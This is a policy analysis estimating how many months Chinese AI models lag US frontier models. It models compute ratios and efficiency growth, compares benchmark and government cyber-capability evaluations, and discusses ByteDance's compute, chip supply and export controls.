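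Scarce compute has probably pushed Chinese teams to work on certain problems, especially memory, slow links and the cost of serving users. It is much harder to show that they are more efficient overall than the US frontier labs. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain would reduce a tenfold compute gap to fourfold only if the US labs had made no gains in the same year. The US labs have more compute for experiments and can read Moonshot's report, so they have very likely made some.

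## How many months a compute gap should cost, and how many it does

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can train roughly what the leader could have trained some time ago. How long ago depends on how fast the leader is progressing, so the tenfold gap can be converted into an expected lag in months and compared with the lag testers measure.

### The expected lag

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods used with it. Suppose that the leader's compute grows g-fold a year and its methods become a-fold more efficient, so that its effective compute grows (g × a)-fold. The follower has 1/R of the leader's compute and learns each method d years late, which leaves it behind by a factor of R × a^d. If L is the lag in years, the leader covered that distance in L years:

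(g × a)^L = R × a^d

Taking logarithms gives

L = (ln R + d ln a) / (ln g + ln a)

With R = 10, g = 4.5, a = 3 and d = 0, the lag is 2.30 / 2.60 = 0.88 years, or about 11 months. If methods don't improve (a = 1), it is 2.30 / 1.50 = 1.53 years, or about 18 months. Better methods shorten the lag even when both sides have them, because a given compute ratio equals fewer months of progress when progress is faster.

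At the first set of growth rates, doubling R adds about three months to the lag, and learning each method half a year late adds two and a half.

The rates of 4.5 and 3 are commonly quoted averages for the years up to 2024, and newer evidence is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 in July 2025, so compute for the largest known runs grew 3.9-fold a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, it grew only 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. OpenAI's compute access grew from about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 to 1.8 million B300 equivalents (about 4.1 million H100 equivalents) a year later. That is a 2.4-fold increase, although the two estimates come from different researchers.

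Moonshot's gain from Kimi K2 to K3 gives a value of 2.5 for a. DeepSeek's step from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash cut training compute by a factor of about 2.3 in roughly five months, which would be sevenfold over a full year. One step by one developer is a thin basis for a yearly rate, but it gives a useful upper case. The table combines these rates with Pilz and Khan's central estimate of R and the two ends of their 80% range, assuming no delay in learning methods:

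| Growth in compute (g) | Growth in efficiency (a) | Lag if R = 6 | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3 | 8.3 months | 10.6 months | 13.3 months |
| 4.5 | 1 | 14.3 months | 18.4 months | 23.1 months |
| 3.9 | 2.5 | 9.4 months | 12.1 months | 15.2 months |
| 2.4 | 2.5 | 12.0 months | 15.4 months | 19.4 months |
| 2.4 | 7 | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 12.3 months |

The growth rates matter at least as much as the uncertainty about R. Even the lowest result is above the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured.

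### Other conversions

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, uses a simpler conversion. It equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, or half to one generation of models (GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation). Alexander doesn't derive the figure. In the formula, one to two years corresponds to effective compute growing between 3.2-fold and tenfold a year, slower than in the first and last rows of the table. The range in generations is a little longer than the range in years, since OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

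Alexander uses the conversion to argue that safety rules would barely shorten the US lead. If the rules added 1% to 2% to the cost of training, a tenfold compute advantage would shrink to about 9.8-fold. At the first set of growth rates, that would shorten the lead by about three days.

Compute alone would predict a gap of two to three years only if the leader's compute grew by just 2.2- to 3.2-fold a year. OpenAI's access to compute has recently grown at a rate within that range. At a faster rate of 4.5-fold a year, compute alone would put DeepSeek, which has 1/51 of OpenAI's compute, 31 months behind. But methods have plainly improved too, and these predictions of two years or more set a to 1, which leaves out half of what drives progress.

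### The measured lag on general tests

Epoch AI's capabilities index scores models on a single scale, even if they were evaluated on different tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release, and GPT-5 scored 150. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and counts back to the last time the best US model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The longest was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, and the shortest was four months.

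The lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops. In December 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. A single reading therefore depends a good deal on which country released a model last.

Figures for 2026 are mostly lower. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI measured from September 2024, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two estimates can differ because a strong US release immediately widens the gap in points, while a lag counted back from the Chinese model grows only as time passes.

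How far Kimi K3, from July 2026, lags behind US models depends heavily on the measure used. scaling01, an independent commentator, used early test results to calculate a preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 between two OpenAI models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, K3 was about a month and a half behind. More than half of that index's weight is on agent tasks and short programming tasks, which are among K3's strengths. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

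The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects, two of them with questions that developers can't download, and committed to the set before seeing the results. It then fitted a statistical model from educational testing, in which the probability that model i solves task j is

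p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ_j − θ_i))

where θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. Each subject counts equally. These are some of the scores behind the estimate:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
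| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as the two-month-old Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like the eight-month-old GPT-5. DeepSeek's figures came from the areas where the model was strongest. CAISI's result doesn't mean those figures were wrong, since V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests.

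### The measured lag on cyber tasks

Hacking is the best-measured skill, because governments worry about open models that anyone can use for attacks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models lag the frontier in this skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

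The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse, falling short of a Claude model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

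That estimate doesn't cover Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two governments' testers tried the model on the same network and asked it to develop a working attack for each of 41 recent security flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
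|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 41 flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wants | not given | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The US average of 76% comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best US models did so six and seven times. The testers did not give the lag in months. K3 had clearly improved on GLM-5.2, but two US models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had just brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

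The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains this weakness. This is plausible because the public versions of US models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a distiller would collect few good examples. If so, hacking tests overstate how far K3 trails in skills that US models demonstrate freely.

By the end of 2026 a Chinese model had matched those jumps. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag is four to five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July. On a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three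 of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

Ten tries are too few to rank the two models, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The conditions were reasonably fair. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models had the same tools and that the testers switched off Mythos 5's safeguards. Moonshot had tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before releasing it, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026). If that worked at all, the model's general ability may be closer to the frontier than its hacking results suggest.

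Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open model on that index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### Estimates side by side

| Source | Model or period | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 months on average |
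| Epoch AI | Open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 5 months |

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also estimated that Chinese open models are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

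Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. No test has yet measured such a widening, but the size of the forecast lag is plausible. If Chinese developers lost the third of their compute that they rent abroad, R would rise by half, and the formula would add about two months at the first set of growth rates, which is the difference between nine months and the long-run average of seven.

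### What biases the measurements

The measured lag depends partly on the choice of tests. Developers publish favorable results, and they can train on tasks that resemble well-known tests. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking or long texts. CAISI's private tests avoid much of this problem, and they showed a lag four times as long as the tests DeepSeek selected. Part of that difference may come from the subjects CAISI chose, since abstract puzzles and hacking make up two of its five equally weighted categories.

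Several widely reported figures give the gap in scores rather than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the distance between the top models "has closed almost completely". A small percentage can still correspond to a lag of many months. GPT-5.5's score on Epoch AI's index is only 5% higher than GPT-5's, but OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other. On tests where most strong models score near the maximum, their scores are close together however much the models really differ.

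**Unreleased US models.** The measured lag starts when a US model is released, which may be long after its developer began using it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If that version could already have matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be eight months behind instead of four to five. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks US labs spend longer on safety testing, perhaps by a month. The release date is the one that matters to someone defending a network, but the date when the lab finished training would be a better measure of what compute can achieve. Outsiders rarely know that date.

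**Open and closed releases.** AISI's figures and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 compare open models with closed ones, using the best open models to represent China. Epoch AI found that the gap between open and closed models is similar to the gap between Chinese and US models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. If a company such as ByteDance had a stronger closed model, the comparison would miss it and overstate China's lag. The release date can also be ambiguous. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service weeks before anyone could download it.

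AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Token limits can favour either side, depending on which model needs more tokens. The tests also don't measure the compute needed to serve a model, so a Chinese model can match a US one in them even if its developer only has the chips to run far fewer copies.

All these estimates measure how long ago US models reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The wait until a Chinese model matches today's best US model can be longer, especially after a large jump. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, but that Chinese models would take 11 months from Mythos Preview's release to match it if they stayed on their overall trend. On the faster trends of Moonshot and Zhipu, the estimate was just under nine months. The formula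 gives the same figure for both lags because it assumes steady growth.

Unreleased models and developers' own benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is, while leaving out closed Chinese models and doing too little to get the best performance from open ones make it look longer. A true average of five to nine months would fit most of the evidence from 2026.

### The advantage needed to explain the measured lag

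If the lag is shorter than the formula predicts, Chinese developers must have made up part of their shortage. The size of the advantage they need, expressed as a multiple of their compute, is

R × a^d / (g × a)^L

With the first set of growth rates, the leader's effective compute grows 4.6-fold in seven months. A tenfold gap would have to act like a 4.6-fold one, so the advantage is 10 / 4.6, or about two. The other growth rates give these values, again with R = 10 and d = 0:

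| g | a | Advantage for a 4-month lag | For 7 months | For 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 2.4 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 2.4 | 7 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

If Chinese developers also learn methods half a year late, the 2.2 in the first row becomes 3.8.

A twofold advantage is easy to explain. With MiniMax's pattern of spending, the gap in final training runs would be about fourfold instead of tenfold, and the formula would then predict a six-month lag without any other advantage. Distillation alone could also provide a twofold advantage, if Epoch AI's guess about how much it saves is right. A steady four-month lag would be harder to explain, because it requires an advantage of about four to six times, and several substitutes for compute would have to work at once.

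## Whether developers with more compute have better models

China's lag behind the US reflects many differences besides compute, including salaries, revenue and how early their companies started. Comparing developers within China removes some of these differences. ByteDance has far more compute than other Chinese developers, but its latest flagship language model trails models from much smaller companies, so compute alone does not determine which developer has the best models.

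### Compute and rankings within China

The table compares Pilz and Khan's estimates of compute with two independent rankings. The Artificial Analysis (2026) index combines nine tests, with 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or answers. Arena has users vote on answers without knowing which models wrote them. The index ranks are for 8 December and come from 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The Arena ranks are for the last full week of November and come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

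| Developer | Compute (B300 equivalents) | Artificial Analysis index | Arena, web development |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 350,000 | Not listed (Seed 2.1 Pro was 21st in August) | Not listed |
| Alibaba | Missing | 15th (Qwen4 Max) | 9th |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | Below 20th (V4.1 Flash) | 22nd |
| Moonshot | Missing | 13th (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 17th |
| Zhipu | Missing | 16th (GLM-5.4) | Not listed |
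| MiniMax | Missing | 12th (M4) | Not listed |

DeepSeek's figure is uncertain too. 虎嗅网 cites a report in which OpenAI has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. By that ratio, DeepSeek could have up to 50,000 B300 equivalents, and ByteDance would still have at least seven times as much.

Evidence about the other four is fragmentary. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips. At eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, and Moonshot disputes the documents. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* looked for traces of a model's initial values in its published weights, then searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. New models from DeepSeek,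 Moonshot and MiniMax matched Blackwell chips, while older ones matched Hopper. The method can't show how many chips a developer has, or prove that the chips that produced the initial values also trained the model.

According to its accounts, MiniMax had a research budget of $141 million for late 2024 to late 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have rented about 8,000 H800s for a year, equivalent to about 3,500 B300s. MiniMax's compute has probably grown a lot since then, but it would have needed to grow a hundredfold to match ByteDance's. Yet MiniMax now has the highest-ranked Chinese model on the index.

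In August, DeepSeek ranked 13 places above ByteDance on the Artificial Analysis index with about a tenth of ByteDance's compute. 雷峰网's *赌注十万亿* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash was eighth and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro 21st, while Kimi K3 was second, Qwen 3.8 Max fourth and GLM-5.2 seventh. DeepSeek V4 Flash has only 13 billion active parameters.

However, ranks can change much faster than compute. Four Chinese models were in the top eight in August, and none was in the top ten in December. Part of the change came from a new version of the Artificial Analysis index in October, which widened the gap between the best model and the best open one from 3 points to 12. US releases in November then raised the top score from 58 to 65, while the best Chinese score rose by one point. A single release can also move a developer several places. GLM-5.4 scored 10 points more than GLM-5.3, which was a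 few months old.

Scores also depend on the compute used to answer the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is larger than the 18-point gap between the best US and Chinese models in December. But Chinese developers can't close the gap just by running their models longer. GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57.

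### Why ByteDance trails

ByteDance presented Seed 2.1 in June as a match for GPT-5.5 in three areas. The company reported that Seed 2.1 Pro got the highest score on GDPval, a test of professional work (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). It did worse in independent evaluations, ranking 16th on a web-development leaderboard that summer, where Kimi K3 was second and GLM-5.2 sixth. Seed may be better at office tasks than at programming, but it also did poorly on the index, which covers both.

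Part of the current gap is because ByteDance's model is older than its rivals'. ByteDance planned to release Doubao 2.2 in August but still hadn't by early December, according to 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿”*. It upgraded 2.1 Pro in September, but its rivals have since released new flagships. Age can't explain the summer results, because Seed 2.1 Pro was only weeks old then.

ByteDance refuses to distil, or train on the outputs of competitors' models, because it wants to learn how to build a leading model itself. The other five companies in the table all appear in the US agencies' September advisory on distillation and ByteDance doesn't, which fits the ranking well. According to 雷峰网, ByteDance banned GPT-generated data from its training sets in April 2023, although an executive at another large Chinese company says ByteDance did distil at first. The policy can explain why ByteDance is behind Chinese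 rivals that distil, but not why it is behind OpenAI or Anthropic, which had no stronger competitor to copy.

ByteDance uses some of its chips to run Doubao, which had 419 million monthly users in September. TMTPost (钛媒体) cites an estimate that running the app cost tens of millions of yuan a day in May. If it cost 30 million yuan ($4.3 million) a day, and each H800 cost $2 an hour, the app would use about 90,000 H800s, equivalent to 39,000 B300s. That is slightly more than DeepSeek's entire compute, but a ninth of ByteDance's.

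ByteDance also uses compute for video and image models, which account for more than half of the tokens on its Doubao models. Training them seems less demanding. 陈 and 高 report that the video model Seedance 2.0 has 200 billion parameters and a core algorithm team of just over ten people. Even if ByteDance used 80% of its compute for consumers and video, it would have 70,000 B300 equivalents left for language models, twice DeepSeek's total. These uses could explain a smaller advantage over DeepSeek, but hardly the lack of one.

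Chip quality isn't a good explanation either. 雷峰网 says export controls limit ByteDance to Nvidia's H20. But an H20 has only 6% or 7% of a B300's processing speed, so ByteDance would need more than five million H20s to reach Pilz and Khan's estimate. Either ByteDance has many chips better than the H20, probably including rented ones, or the estimate is far too high.

陈 and 高 report that ByteDance's cloud business sells about half of all access to AI models in China, but much of that use is for video and images. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, also gives ByteDance an enormous supply of video. Everlyn and colleagues call its Seedance model the state of the art in video generation. ByteDance leads in video, where its data are richest, and trails in coding, where it has few records of people working, as one would expect if data mattered more than compute. Video was also a less crowded field,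 which may explain part of ByteDance's lead.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in November that data was still Seed's main problem, according to reports cited by 钛媒体. He thought ByteDance might not fully catch up with the frontier until 2029 or 2030. ByteDance's office agent, Doubao Work, which passed 8 million daily users within three months of its August launch, could supply better records.

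**Organisation.** Until August, Seed had separate teams for text, code and vision, each with its own data and post-training staff. It then created four departments: pre-training data, reinforcement learning, post-training for office work, and post-training for conversation. Managers have also tried to end the company's habit of having several teams compete on the same problem. 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* describes a dispute over direction, after which Zhou Chang left and Zeng Yan, who had led pre-training for Seedance, rose in the company.

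Duplicated work would waste both compute and data, so the reorganisation addressed a real problem. But critics can easily find fault with the organisation of any company that has fallen behind, and the same company also produced Seedance, which succeeded.

ByteDance started late on coding. To catch up, Zhang personally recruited Guo Daya, a leading DeepSeek researcher, and the company put Guo in charge of all of Seed's coding research. Alibaba, which had also started late, put more people and resources into coding at about the same time and got results sooner. IT之家 reported that a version of Qwen 3.8 Max entered Arena's web-development leaderboard in first place in late August. Qwen4 Max was ninth in November. Evidently a large company can overcome a late start within months, although Alibaba may have had help from distillation.

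Distillation and coding data together best explain ByteDance's strength in video, its weakness in coding and the success of Chinese rivals with fewer chips. ByteDance is also behind partly by choice, since its managers have said they accept a temporary lag. Its compute is still useful, because without it ByteDance could hardly lead in video and serve hundreds of millions of people while refusing to distil.

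### The planned model with more than five trillion parameters

ByteDance is discussing a language model that would use its compute advantage much more directly. 陈 and 高 report that it would have more than five trillion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 and 2.4 trillion for Qwen 3.8 Max. The Financial Times put the number at ten trillion, according to 雷峰网. One person close to Seed called the project a gamble. It was at an early stage in August, and ByteDance may never release the model.

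Zhu Wenjia, who leads post-training at ByteDance's Seed, argues that small models do well on routine tasks but struggle with rare ones, Yicai Global reports. ByteDance had already scaled up pre-training for its video model, Seedance. Most other developers of video models saw little to gain from larger pre-training runs in 2025 and moved their effort to post-training. Seedance 2.0 became the leading video model.

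The compute for the final run would be affordable. If the model used the same proportion of its parameters for each token as Kimi K3, a five-trillion-parameter version would have about 186 billion active parameters. Training it on 35 trillion tokens would take

6 × 1.86 × 10^11 × 3.5 × 10^13 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

This is roughly the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. At 20% of peak 8-bit speed, a tenth of ByteDance's compute could finish a run this size in two weeks, while a tenth of DeepSeek's would take almost five months. With 200 trillion tokens, ByteDance's run would take 82 days. That run would also need far more data, which could take more compute to generate than the run itself.

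A large improvement over other Chinese models would suggest that ByteDance had been using its compute badly, not that compute mattered little. A disappointing result would point to data or skill. Neither outcome would settle the question, because ByteDance has also changed its teams, leaders and data supply since Seed 2.1.

### Meta and xAI

Some US developers also have a lot of compute but don't lead overall. Meta is one of the four companies that together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. xAI, which Arena now lists as SpaceXAI, has access to SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre. Pilz and Khan's figures imply that the three US developers in their top five besides OpenAI and Anthropic have an average of about 1.1 million B300 equivalents. If Meta and xAI are both in that group, they probably have several times as much compute as ByteDance.

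Meta does well on some tests. Its Muse Wonder was fourth on Arena's text board in November, with 1,512 points to the leader's 1,527. Arena uses Elo ratings, a system from chess, in which a lead of d points gives an expected share of wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 15-point lead means that users preferred the leader in only 52% of direct comparisons. A version of Muse Wonder also came first on one of the nine tests in the October index. But Meta had no model in the index's top ten in December. Meta appears to be near the frontier in conversation but behind on the long, difficult tasks that make up more than half of the index.

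xAI is further behind, at least in web development. Its Grok 4.7 was 29th on Arena's board with 1,639 points, below models from Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Tencent. By the same formula, users would prefer Alibaba's Qwen4 Max in about 66% of comparisons. The result covers only one kind of work, and xAI is planning a much larger model. It has already increased the size of Grok's base model from 500 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion and has said the next will have 6 trillion, according to 陈 and 高. xAI and ByteDance are making a similar bet.

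### The overall leaders all have a lot of compute

No developer with as little compute as DeepSeek leads the world overall. The top ten models on the December index all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul also describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three, despite other US companies' spending on their models.

Chinese developers have led on individual tests. Kimi K3 topped Arena's web-development board in July, as IT之家 reported, and Kimi K3.1 Pro got the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests in the October index. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, K3.1 Pro scored 37% to Claude Opus 5.5's 68%. A developer with limited compute can do very well at a few skills by concentrating on them, but to lead overall it needs good data and enough training in every skill.

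OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can also develop several strong models at once. Besides its flagship, each has a second-tier model that scored between 54 and 57 in December, well above MiniMax-M4's 47. More compute for experiments probably helps, because a developer then doesn't have to choose between improving a small model and a large one.

### What so few cases can show

The world's leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all have a lot of compute, which is consistent with compute being necessary to lead. But it isn't sufficient, since ByteDance, Meta and xAI also have a lot and don't lead.

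The evidence that compute is necessary is weaker than it looks. Take the six Chinese developers in the table and five US ones, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and suppose that each of the US developers has more compute than any of the Chinese ones. If compute made no difference and the three leaders were a random draw from the 11, the chance that all three would come from the five richest is

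(5 × 4 × 3) / (11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 6%

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation can't show that compute is the cause. The five developers with the most compute are also the five American ones. The leaders among them have more experience with large models, pay higher salaries and have more customers whose work they can learn from. With only 11 developers and so many differences between them, no statistical method could reliably separate these effects.

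Developers with good models can also get more compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips with money from customers and investors attracted by their models. Some of the link between compute and rank would therefore exist even if extra chips did little to improve the next model. DeepSeek's small supply of compute may partly result from its choice to give models away and charge low prices, as well as from export controls. ByteDance and Meta are useful exceptions because they can pay for chips with profits from other businesses. They were able to buy compute before they had a leading language model, and neither has taken the lead so far.

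## What more compute would change by 2028

Chinese developers' compute in 2028 will depend on how many AI chips China can make and how many US chips its companies can buy, rent or smuggle. Some of the forecasts can already be compared with production in 2026.

### How many chips China can make

In December 2025, Chris McGuire forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes each year would fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire works at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, and argues for keeping export controls. He expected Huawei to make five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but the percentage would still fall because Nvidia would also make more chips and its new ones would be much faster.

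Those percentages come from assumptions that McGuire made deliberately generous to Huawei. In the median case, Huawei makes half as many chips and its share drops from just under 3% to 1%. Epoch AI's later estimates are closer to the generous case:

| | McGuire, median case | McGuire, generous case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
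| Nvidia chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power, 2026 | about 2% | 4% | 3.8% |

Huawei's 2026 chips add up to about 390,000 B300 equivalents, more than twice the upper end of the range IFP gave in October 2025. Nvidia's output also grew faster than IFP expected, so Huawei's share stayed small.

Huawei may struggle to repeat even this. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and China makes very little of it. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese HBM. About 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile should run out this year. The other 750,000 use slower memory, so they are better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers.

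With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI. If Huawei also received ten times that much HBM through smuggling, its 2028 output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The 1% estimate excludes chips with slower memory, so it is too low if Huawei keeps making them in large numbers. However, Huawei's published plans don't include more of these chips.

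Processors are a smaller problem for now. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend processors. Epoch AI expects that as China makes more memory, the speed of each chip will become the main limit, because SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

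Citic Securities, a Chinese brokerage, is more hopeful. It says Huawei's Ascend 950DT has reached 40% of the inference performance of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This is plausible, since the 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a B300 and about 22% of its 8-bit speed. But Citic recommended Chinese chip shares in the same note, and its figure doesn't cover training.

Chinese chips could still handle much more training in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to use them for V5. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. At 10% utilisation, they could together perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, eight times what Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. Developers will need many of these chips for inference, but the rest could train several models of the size Chinese companies build today.

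Chinese chipmakers have also gained share in China's AI chip market while that market has shrunk. The finance portal 中金在线 puts their share above 60%. It also cites the research firm IDC, which counted 991,000 AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, 26% fewer than a year earlier.

Chinese chips alone can't stop the compute gap from growing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. If Huawei adds 880,000 in 2026 and a million in each of the next two years, and other Chinese chipmakers add a quarter as much as Huawei, the total at the end of 2028 would be 5.6 million. That is less than three times the 2025 total, while OpenAI's compute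 grew about 2.4-fold in 2026 alone.

### How US policy changes the ratio

The Rhodium Group's ratios are for total compute, while IFP's cover only the chips each side would acquire in 2026, so they vary much more with policy.

| Policy | US compute as a multiple of China's | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement against rental and smuggling, no H200 sales | 12 in 2027, then 17 or 5 in 2030 | Rhodium Group |
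| Chinese firms rent through large US cloud companies | 7 in 2027, then 5 or 3 in 2030 | Rhodium Group |
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 | IFP |
| No exports, but 4% of US chips smuggled to China | 11 to 12 | IFP |
| Nvidia sells China a halved Blackwell chip | About 4 | IFP |
| All US chipmakers sell comparable chips | 0.9 | IFP |

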